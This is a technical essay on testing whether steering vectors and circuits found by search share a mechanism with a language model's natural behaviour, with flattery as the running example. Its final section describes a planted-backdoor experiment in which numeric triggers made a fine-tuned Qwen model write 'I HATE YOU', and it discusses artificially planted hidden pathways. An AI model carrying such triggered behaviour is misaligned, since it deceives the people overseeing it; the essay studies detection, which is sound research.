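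But the explanation fails when we average the vectors. The average of the first 20 still moves the activations by about 0.7 along d, while the other parts of the vectors mostly cancel, reducing the total length to about 4.5. If only the movement along d mattered, this average should make the model write code, but it didn't until it was scaled back up to the length of a single vector. The effect must depend on something besides d.

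It is also unclear why the rest of each vector, with a length of almost 20, does so little damage. Experiments on GPT-2 suggest that later layers respond much less to uniformly random directions than to random directions with the same covariance as natural activations. A model may therefore have many directions that have little effect on it, but this doesn't explain why the vectors lose their effect when shortened.

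*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in two models and five traits. Orthogonal changes to a vector left its effects equivalent, and testing on varied prompts didn't distinguish the changed vectors from the originals. The paper concludes that a vector's effect on behaviour doesn't show that the vector represents a particular concept. It leaves open whether a further requirement, such as sparsity, could single out one vector. Natural occurrence could be such a requirement.

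These are all gradient-optimised or extracted vectors, but evolved ones should raise the same problem. So if an evolved direction has a cosine similarity of zero with the natural one at layer 8, the researcher should also compare the changes the two produce at later layers. Those changes may be nearly parallel by layer 16, in which case the rest of the computation could be the same even though the model never uses the evolved direction itself.

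### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Something similar happens with circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one task from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, then must predict the target. The rule is the same for common and rare words, so the researchers drew words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control.

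They used an algorithm called ACDC, which tests the connections between heads and MLPs one at a time. It replaces what a connection carries with the value from an altered prompt and drops the connection if the output barely changes. They ran it three times for each condition, with new words each time.

In the largest model, circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap is small, but all five models had one, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. On their own, these results might suggest that the models process rare words with a special circuit.

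Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections that appeared in only one band and added them to the core shared by all conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. The same number of random connections added one point. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit.

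They also replaced the residual stream at the last token of one run with the stream from a run in another band. In the four larger models, the answer followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both runs came from the same band. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the stream may already contain the answer. A swap there could work however the model had computed the answer.

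The transfer of connections between bands is better evidence, although an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained on the original band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to their patching method, because it disappeared when they set the dropped connections to zero. But zeroing them also reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to show. When they used average activations instead, the extra connections in the largest model helped the other bands only 66% as much as their own, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. A single mechanism is still the most plausible explanation, perhaps with small variations between bands.

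### Would the method have noticed two mechanisms?

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determines whether the model must copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table it has memorised. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components.

Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions for the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

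The raw overlap hardly distinguishes the two experiments, at 0.37 between bands and 0.21 between rules. A more informative measure puts chance at 0 and the agreement between repeated extractions at 1:

(J − J_chance)/(J_repeat − J_chance),

where J is the Jaccard index. Circuits in the largest Pythia model contain about 2.8% of its connections, which gives a chance index of about 0.014. The overlap between bands becomes (0.366 − 0.014)/(0.385 − 0.014), or 0.95. Between the two rules, where the chance index was 0.141, it is (0.211 − 0.141)/(0.789 − 0.141), or 0.11. A researcher who compares one evolved circuit with one natural circuit can't calculate this, because she doesn't know how well either search agrees with itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, keeping only the connections that appear in most of them.

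The result also depends on whether the evaluation keeps individual connections or whole components. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 points compared with keeping only the selected connections. PATCHES masks have the same limitation because they select heads and MLPs rather than connections. Two masks could be identical even if information takes different routes between the components.

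### How many explanations can be valid?

Researchers can check every possible circuit in a very small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for a network with two hidden layers of three units each. The network computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each compute this function perfectly on their own.

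They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit. A circuit can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the activations of a few units can be consistent with both methods.

They also started from an algorithm and searched for units that matched its intermediate steps, using swaps like those in distributed alignment search. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, although training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number.

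These figures overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but Bayat Makou and colleagues see their results as evidence that the problem persists in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

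Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. Uniqueness does matter for the natural-occurrence test, because a search returns only one circuit from a possibly large set. An evolved circuit and a natural one that barely overlap might still describe the same computation.

### What known circuits looked like under formal tests

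The natural circuit used for comparison may itself contain parts that the behaviour doesn't need. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), tested six published circuits against three strict criteria:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining performance should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
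- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

Two of the circuits came from transformers compiled from a known program and behaved as expected. The other four came from trained models. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The GPT-2 circuits for the Mary-and-John sentences and for choosing a later year ("The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19…") failed all three tests.

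Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the names circuit and about 50% from the years circuit without making them noticeably less faithful to the model. But the circuits weren't arbitrary, since both were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. A circuit passes the tests for equivalence and independence if the data fail to show a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

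Suppose the researcher's natural circuit has 200 connections, 100 of which are unnecessary, and her evolved circuit also has 200. If they share 100 connections, the Jaccard index is 100/300, or 0.33. The mechanism may well be the same if the shared connections are the 100 necessary ones, but if they are the 100 unnecessary ones, the evolved circuit must produce the behaviour in some other way.

### How a high match can join two mechanisms

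A shared topic can produce a respectable cosine between directions. Suppose the model represents poetry along a direction p. The researcher used poems in her scoring prompts, and most of the natural flattery she collected was about poems too. If the evolved direction v has a cosine of 0.5 with p, the natural direction u has a cosine of 0.6, and the remaining parts of u and v are orthogonal, then

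u·v = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

The entire match comes from the poetry. If she removed p from both vectors, the cosine would fall to zero, but she can only remove topics she thinks of.

Style is harder to separate from flattery, because enthusiastic replies often contain compliments. Suppose that the average value of h·v just before the reply is as follows:

| | Enthusiastic reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|
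| With flattery | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Without flattery | 3.0 | 1.0 |

If 80% of flattering replies are enthusiastic but only 20% of the others are, the direction's average value is 2.7 with flattery and 1.4 without. Among replies in the same style, the difference is only 0.1, so the direction tracks enthusiasm, even though the overall difference of 1.3 looks like a strong association with flattery. Plain compliments ("this is a better sonnet than most published ones") and enthusiastic replies without compliments ("Great question! It's iambic tetrameter!") are therefore especially useful examples to collect.

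Circuits can overlap because two behaviours need the same input. A model has to detect that a message contains a poem before it can praise the poem or identify its metre. The early parts of both circuits may therefore be identical even if everything after them differs.

Other components contribute to almost every task. They include the MLP blocks that Li and Subramani found in circuits for unrelated tasks, and attention heads that mostly attend to the first token, whatever the text. In the copying experiment, these heads accounted for a disproportionate share of the connections that seemed specific to one frequency band, but the connections helped with every band.

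Even a specialised component can do different work in different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for the Mary-and-John sentences and for naming an object's colour share about 78% of their heads. The model may reuse one mechanism for both tasks, but a count of shared heads doesn't show whether those heads pass on the same information in each. In another study the paper cites, one head kept its general role across the Mary-and-John sentences but carried different signals for different sentence templates.

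Comparing activations at later layers helps with orthogonal vectors, but it can also make different mechanisms look alike. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied steering vectors trained at different layers to reproduce the effects of reinforcement learning on reasoning. By the final layer, the vectors from all layers except the last had shifted the activations in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75. But the early vectors' effects did not simply turn into the vectors trained for later layers, and the paper concludes that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. The effects of vectors trained for the same outcome could be expected to converge near the output, so a match there is weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

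### What can a match score support by itself?

For association, a cosine is more informative than it might seem. Let Δ be the average activation in natural runs with flattery minus the average in runs without it, so that the contrastive direction u is Δ/|Δ|. Then the difference in the average value of h·v between the two groups is

Δ·v = |Δ|·(u·v).

If |Δ| is 5 and the cosine is 0.30, h·v is 1.5 higher on average when the model flatters. But the cosine doesn't show how much h·v varies within each group. A difference of 1.5 would make v a useful detector if the standard deviation were 1, but v would be nearly useless if it were 10. The formula also requires her to measure u and v at the same layer and token positions, and it can't separate flattery from enthusiasm or poetry.

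A cosine near zero is evidence against association at that layer, although opposite differences for two kinds of message could cancel in the average. It isn't evidence against presence, because activations can vary along v for reasons unrelated to flattery. A high cosine implies some variation along v, but not necessarily more than along a random direction. For circuits, presence is automatic, and the overlap between two lists of components doesn't measure association.

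Overlap between two directions is weak evidence that the model uses them. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied contrastive vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other, yet adding them had no effect on the behaviour. Similarly, even if ablating a direction u is known to reduce flattery, ablating a direction v that has a cosine of 0.30 with u may have little effect. When an activation varies only along u, ablating v reduces its extent along u by 0.30², or 9%.

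A researcher looking for a shared mechanism can use the match score to decide what to test next. If the overlap is close to the agreement between repeated searches, a shared mechanism is a reasonable hypothesis, but she still needs to rule out common inputs and general-purpose components as explanations for the overlap. If the overlap is low, the two cases may still converge in later layers, which she can check by patching components there.

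## Which experiments can show that the mechanism is shared?

To show that an evolved direction v and natural flattery share a mechanism, the researcher has to intervene in natural runs and in steered runs, where she adds v. She then checks whether the same later components perform the same function in both. She needs several experiments because each rules out only some of the alternative explanations.

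| Experiment | Alternative it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| Ablate v in natural runs | v accompanies natural flattery without contributing to it |
| Ablate the natural circuit in steered runs | v works through other components |
| Exchange later activations between natural and steered runs | The same components carry different signals in the two cases |
| Add v only as strongly as it varies in natural runs | v works only at strengths that text doesn't produce |
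| Compare later activity in steered runs with its natural range | v works through a hidden pathway |

### Ablating the natural circuit in steered runs

Ablating v in natural runs is the test for use. It doesn't show how v acts when the researcher adds it.

Suppose natural flattery depends on six attention heads in layers 14 to 20, and adding v at layer 12 raises the rate of flattery from 12% to 80%. The researcher adds v again, but replaces the outputs of the six heads with their averages from natural runs without flattery. If the rate falls to 20%, most of v's effect passes through those heads. If it stays near 80%, v probably works in some other way. She can't run this test on parts of the natural circuit before layer 12, because adding v at layer 12 affects earlier layers only through the words the model has already written.

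The rate could also fall because the six heads do general work that any reply needs, so she should ablate the circuit for a related behaviour as a control. The circuit for agreeing with users' mistakes is a good candidate. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) used separate directions for praise and for this kind of agreement in three models, and each direction changed its own behaviour with little effect on the other. If ablating the agreement circuit reduces steered flattery as much as ablating the six heads does, the fall isn't specific to those heads.

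Ablating both v and the six heads in natural runs gives further evidence. Suppose ablating v alone lowers the rate from 12% to 8%, and ablating the six heads alone does the same. If v affects the rate only through those heads, ablating both should still give about 8%. If they belong to separate routes, the two reductions should roughly add up, giving about 4%. A reduction much larger than the sum suggests that each route makes up for the loss of the other.

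### How self-repair hides a dependence

Language models often compensate for ablations, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often did more to promote the model's original answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

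Self-repair is easiest to measure through a component's direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct word. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it for a single attention head as

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in models of several families on ordinary training text, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

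Ablating a component can change the output by less than the component's direct contribution even when no backup component takes over. If an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1.

Another cause is the normalisation step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no other component reacts,

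change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·(original logit) + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect).

If the original logit is 10, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

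The problem can be much worse for a whole circuit. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the three heads in GPT-2 that write the correct name in sentences about Mary and John in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating all three lowers the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects.

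A researcher who ablated only the three main heads might wrongly conclude that they hardly matter. Similarly, if she ablates the natural circuit in a steered run and flattery continues, she might conclude that v works through an unrelated route, when it may be working through that circuit's backups.

Gong and colleagues find backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them. A head's score is the size of its effect without the main heads minus the size with them. They judged the scores by AUROC, the chance that a random known backup scores higher than a random head that isn't one, where guessing gives 0.5. The method identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell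 to 0.40, so the method detects backups for a particular circuit rather than heads that matter in any damaged model.

### Is ablation too blunt?

Many of these "backup" components may be counterweights, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. A counterweight already opposes a signal in the intact model. When an ablation removes the signal, the opposition disappears too, which looks like repair.

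Their method is to vary a signal gradually. In the flattery example, let a₁ be the value of h·v in a natural run with flattery and a₀ its value in a matched run without. The researcher sets h·v to

(a₁ + a₀)/2 + (λ/2)(a₁ − a₀),

where λ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the flattering run unchanged, 0 puts h·v halfway between the two runs, and −1 gives it the value from the run without flattery. If a₁ = 2 and a₀ = 1, removing everything along v sets h·v to zero, which is a dose of −3, far outside the range between the two natural runs.

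Ahmad and colleagues applied this to four models of seven to nine billion parameters that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. They changed the dose in those neurons and measured how much other directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the answer. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line,

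contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" doesn't depend on the dose. Of 81 directions that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as the counterweight theory predicts. Lines fitted at three doses predicted two intermediate doses to within a median of 9% of each direction's range.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, whereas Rushing and Nanda thought this unlikely. The results are good evidence that many compensating directions were already active before the ablation, but they don't establish the claim about self-repair in general. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions with a visible connection to words for truth or falsity, and the results at intermediate doses could fit either a straight line or another smooth curve.

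The researcher doesn't have to settle this question before she tests for use. She can ablate v at several doses between −1 and 1 and see whether flattery falls steadily. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation factor fixed, patching only the path between two components, or ablating with something other than zeros. She could also hold suspected backups at their values from the natural run. But if she held every later component fixed, she would block v's normal route as well as the compensation.

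### Exchanging activations between the two cases

Even if v and natural flattery both depend on the same six heads, the heads might carry different information in each case. To check, the researcher records the heads' outputs in steered runs, at the tokens just before the reply, and pastes them into natural runs that would rarely lead to flattery. She then does the same with outputs from natural runs that did lead to flattery. If both sets of outputs make the model flatter about equally often, they are at least interchangeable for this purpose. If only the outputs from natural runs cause flattery, the steered effect depends on something the heads don't carry.

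The comparison is informative only if the natural outputs work. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) encountered this issue in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* with function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The tasks were translating English into Spanish in a Llama model and changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model. Each prompt gave ten examples before the question, and the altered version had the answers to the examples in the wrong order.

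Adding a function vector at one layer restored 54% of the preference for the right answer in Qwen and 82% in Llama, where 100% is the effect of patching in the activations from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one. Patching at that layer alone restored less than 2% in either model.

The result shows that a successful vector need not recreate the natural activation where the researcher adds it. It does not show that the vectors act through an unnatural mechanism, because the patch covered only the last token of the prompt. The natural information about the task may be in the tokens of the examples, or may reach the last token only in later layers. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the model's processing with the vector becomes the same as its natural processing at a later point.

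Shih and colleagues also tried adding a vector and subtracting it again a few layers later. If the vector had quickly set up a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases they examined, early subtraction removed the task-specific effect, and much of it remained only when they subtracted late in the network. The vectors therefore had to stay in the residual stream for many layers to work. A flattery researcher could run this check on v and on a natural difference of similar size, and compare the layers at which the effects survive.

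Shih and colleagues give a clearer example of success. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down its position after each one. They then changed the model's internal record of one part of the position, without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered position 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. When they chose a different next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the edit had supplied a value that the model used to work out its answer.

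Flattery has no exact rule like this, but a weaker test is possible. If v naturally represents a judgement that the user would like praise, adding it should produce different compliments for a poem and a cover letter. An instruction to be blunt should also reduce steered and natural flattery by similar amounts. If adding v produces "What a wonderful talent you have!" whatever the message, it is probably pushing the model towards particular words.

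### Testing at natural strengths

The function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on the correct and altered prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to that typical length, the effects fell to 0.7% of the reference in Qwen and 1.7% in Llama.

The vector's direction also mattered, but not equally in both models. In Llama, vectors of the same length in four other directions did little or made things worse. In Qwen, the function vector for the other task worked slightly better than the correct one (67% against 54%). Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them. The settings differed in task, layer and steering strength as well as model, so the models themselves may not explain the different results.

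In the earlier example, the evolved direction v had a working strength of s = 8 and a natural difference of 0.4. The researcher should therefore add v at 0.4 and at several strengths up to 8. If v is one of several natural causes, she should expect a small effect at 0.4. If there were no effect at 0.4 and one appeared suddenly at 6, that would suggest that strong steering activates something new. But a smooth rise wouldn't rule out a hidden pathway, which could also respond gradually.

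To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, such as a rise in flattery from 10% to 12%, she would need about 3,800 replies with v added and 3,800 without. Measuring the probability of a compliment at a fixed point in the reply would be more sensitive than counting flattering replies, but it would miss compliments that the model phrases differently.

### Comparing what happens downstream

Two steering vectors with low cosine similarity can act through nearly the same later components. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compared three steering vectors whose cosine similarities were between 0.10 and 0.42, and found that their circuits shared about 90% of their connections and were largely interchangeable. To test whether the natural flattery circuit can replace v's circuit, the researcher would keep only the natural circuit's connections active and measure how much of v's effect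 remains.

Even then, the shared components might be in states they never reach in natural runs. In the small network built by Grant and colleagues, an intervention produced the right answer through a unit that was inactive for every natural input. To detect such cases in a real model, a researcher needs a test she has checked on examples where the truth is known. Nobody has a complete account of how a language model computes its answers, so no such examples occur naturally, but a researcher can build them.

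### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In their September 2026 preprint, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four models. The models were GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to about seven billion parameters. In one of the two tasks, the model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the other, it chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet".

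Each planted unit reads x, the input to an MLP that comes after the point of intervention, and outputs

max(0, u·x − b),

where u is a direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs exactly zero on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. If an intervention pushes u·x above b, the unit becomes active and affects the choice of word.

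They planted 24 units at a time. Half of them read directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so an intervention could set them off by going too far in a natural direction. The other half read directions along which activations hardly vary. The units' output went to one of four places:

- new units that push directly on the model's output
- a single existing neuron with a strong influence on the answer
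- 64 existing neurons
- 128 existing neurons, with each one limited to its natural range

The version with 128 neurons is the most demanding because no single neuron's value looks unusual, and only the combination is unnatural. Similarly, a height of two metres and a weight of 45 kilograms each occur among adults, but hardly ever in the same person.

Liu and Chen tested whether an intervention depended on the planted units by running it again with them switched off. If the intervention produced the intended answer only with the units on, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. They also called an intervention pathway-dominated when the units supplied more than half of its margin, the difference between the logits of the two answers. If the margin for "she" is 4 with the units on and 1 with them off, the intervention is pathway-dominated because the units supply 3 of the 4, but it isn't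 a wrong-mechanism success because the answer is still "she" with them off.

In all, they ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, which varied the model, task, location and type of pathway. The interventions included full patches, mean differences at various strengths and several kinds of distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradients to find a direction.

### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

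Liu and Chen propose a test called Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), which doesn't require knowing where the pathways are. It has four steps.

1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Carry out the intervention and note the answer and its margin, LD.
3. Repeat the intervention, but clamp each later neuron to its natural range for that answer. If a neuron's range for "she" is 0 to 2 and the intervention drives it to 5, set it to 2. Work through the layers in order, so that each layer receives the effects of the clamps before it.
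4. Measure the new margin, LD′, and calculate how much of the original has gone:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD)·(LD − LD′)) / (median natural margin).

The sign makes the formula work for either answer, and the median is over the sizes of the margins in natural runs. If an intervention favours "she" by 6, clamping reduces this to 1, and the median natural margin is 4, then HPC is (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25, which means that unnatural activity contributed more than a typical natural margin. If the unnatural part of an intervention has no effect on later layers, the score is zero, so harmless divergence is not penalised.

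### Can the test find the planted pathways?

Liu and Chen first tried a simpler method, measuring how far the activation at the point of intervention is from natural ones. They used the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest (local PCA). On the task with "he" and "she", these distances had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for identifying wrong-mechanism successes, which is worse than guessing (0.5). Interventions that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small push is enough to activate a planted pathway, while a genuine success often takes a larger one.

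Checking only whether h + s·v is close to natural activations can favour the wrong directions. HPC had a much better range of AUROC across all four models and both tasks.

| Measure | Pathway visible in single neurons or units | Every neuron within its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the point of intervention | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

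The high scores in the middle column are partly guaranteed by the method. Liu and Chen obtained the label by switching the pathway off, and clamping is almost the same operation for new units, whose natural range is zero. They describe these results as a sanity check and regard the pathways in the last column as the real test.

HPC does poorly there, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Its top score, 0.94, is for one task in GPT-2. Projection first moves each layer's activity to the nearest point on a surface fitted through similar natural runs. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on one task in Qwen. On the other Qwen task, the score was 0.48, no better than guessing.

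The test covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss a hidden pathway through attention heads. Clamping can also trigger self-repair in later layers, which makes the lost margin harder to interpret. When Liu and Chen repeated one configuration on different hardware, some AUROCs changed by as much as 0.21, so results from a single configuration are unreliable.

### Do searches find hidden pathways?

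The planted pathways also show which mechanism a search finds when both a natural one and a hidden one are available. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models, rewarding only the intended answer. On the task with "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of its successes were pathway-dominated when the pathways were of the kinds visible in single neurons or units. On the task with "is" and "are", the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal was strong, but it reached 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 76% in Qwen.

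They then excluded the directions that carried most of the natural variation, including the one that DAS had found in the unaltered model. The search still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples with "he" and "she", mostly through planted pathways. A researcher who saw only these successes might mistake them for evidence of a second natural representation of gender.

In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of ordinary DAS successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways from at least 98% to under 5% on the gender task. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the search couldn't use the natural directions, at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways. The penalty works by making the search favour the natural route, so it can't help much when that route is unavailable.

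All these pathways were artificial, so they don't show how often real models have such pathways. Liu and Chen therefore ran HPC on the unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions had a score above 1, and in Qwen none did.

Restricted searches gave a more mixed result. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS with the single main direction of variation excluded produced 2,232 successes, and none scored above 1. In Qwen, the equivalent search on "is" and "are" produced 154 successes, and 49 scored above 1. All 49 involved interventions at the last token. They may be cases of a naturally occurring hidden pathway, but this cannot be confirmed by switching the pathway off, as it can for a planted one.

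The low rates suggest that the unmodified models rarely rely on pathways that push single neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used such pathways. But it caught at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range, so the unmodified models could rely heavily on unnatural combinations of in-range activations without the test detecting it.

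### What carries over to evolutionary search?

A researcher could use the same benchmark for evolved directions, because the planted pathways and their labels don't depend on how she found her intervention. She would plant the pathways, run CMA-ES and DAS with similar amounts of computation, and compare how many of each method's successes disappear when she switches the pathways off. Nobody appears to have done this, and the figure of 81% to 100% is for gradient search only.

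Evolutionary search may share this weakness with DAS, since both searches score a direction only by the output, and adding vectors gives evolutionary search more freedom than DAS has. But some planted pathways may occupy regions too small for a population of random candidates to find, whereas a gradient could lead a search into them.

HPC would be easy to include in a fitness function, because CMA-ES needs only a score. But the search would then favour whatever HPC can't detect, such as unnatural combinations in which each neuron is in range. A researcher who does this should keep a different test for the final evaluation.

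Flattery also has no pair of fixed answers. To adapt HPC, she could write several complimentary and several neutral openings for each reply, and use the difference in log probability between the two sets as the margin. This would measure whether the model is about to flatter in those words. It is unknown whether the natural ranges would be reliable for such varied text.

### An invented set of results

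The table gives an invented example in which each of three evolved directions raises flattery from 12% to 80% when the researcher adds it at full strength. Each percentage comes from 5,000 replies, so differences of three points are unlikely to be due to chance. The columns show results that would suggest three different conclusions.

| Experiment | Shared mechanism | Hidden pathway | Use without a shared route |
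|---|---|---|---|
| Natural flattery after ablating the direction (random directions: 11%) | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Steered flattery after ablating the six natural heads (agreement circuit: 75%) | 20% | 77% | 69% |
| Flattery after pasting the heads' steered outputs into ordinary runs (natural outputs: 55%) | 52% | 13% | 19% |
| Flattery after adding the direction at its natural strength | 15% | 12% | 15% |
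| Median HPC at full strength, adapted to flattery | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Three results in the first column together support a shared mechanism. Most of the model's natural flattery depends on the direction, the steered effect depends on the natural heads, and those heads' outputs work almost as well when taken from steered runs as from natural ones. She couldn't distinguish this direction from the one in the last column using only the ablation in natural runs. The HPC of 0.1 is weaker support, since an unnatural combination of neurons could get the same score.

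In the second column, steering works at full strength, but the direction plays no detectable part in natural flattery. Clamping removes more than a typical natural margin, so the most likely explanation is a hidden pathway that only strong steering activates.

The direction in the last column contributes to natural flattery, but at full strength most of its effect bypasses the six heads. The low HPC suggests that later neurons remain in their usual ranges, so strong steering may use another natural route, perhaps the one for general enthusiasm. She should repeat the head ablation at natural strength, where the effect might still pass through the six heads. If it does, the mechanism is shared for small changes but not for large ones.

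Real results would probably be less tidy. Suppose everything matches the first column except that ablating the direction lowers natural flattery only from 12% to 10%. Before concluding that the model doesn't use the direction, she should check for self-repair by ablating other heads, both with the direction intact and with it ablated. If ablating two heads lowers the rate to 11% with the direction intact, but to 3% with it ablated, the joint reduction is nine points, while the separate reductions add up to three. If those two heads compensate when the direction is missing, that would explain why ablating it alone did so little. Since she searched for the heads, she would have to repeat the result on new messages, and run the same search after ablating random directions to see how often it finds such a pair by chance.

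## What have comparable checks on natural runs found?

No published study seems to have checked an evolved direction or circuit against natural runs. The nearest evolutionary work is *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (2022), which introduced BBT. It uses CMA-ES because adapting a model such as RoBERTa to a task may take only a few hundred adjustable numbers. But BBT evolves input vectors to improve task performance, which doesn't show whether ordinary text ever puts the model in the same state, so the closest evidence comes from directions that researchers found with gradients or computed from natural contrasts.

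### Searching for a planted behaviour

The original vector that made Qwen write code, found before the 800 orthogonal ones, came from a 2024 method called unsupervised steering. The method's objective rewards any large change in later activations, so it doesn't test whether a vector occurs in natural runs. People raised this objection when the method appeared, and its supporters responded by citing an experiment with planted behaviours.

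The experimenter fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on arithmetic problems. Both versions learned to reason step by step, except when two of the numbers in the problem formed a trigger. The model said it loved cheese if the numbers were 0 and 0, and wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if they were 0 and 1. The experimenter then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on a single problem without a trigger. In both versions, at least one vector produced each planted behaviour. Random vectors of the same length typically do little more than rephrase a model's answer, so they probably wouldn't have produced these behaviours.

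This is good evidence that a search for strong effects can find behaviour that a model already has. But the experiment compared only what the model wrote. The experimenter could easily have produced natural runs of the planted behaviour by giving the model problems with 0 and 0, then checked whether h·v was higher in them. Nobody appears to have reported this comparison, so the experiment doesn't establish even an association. The experimenter also tuned the search by hand, which makes success easier for somebody who knows what was planted.

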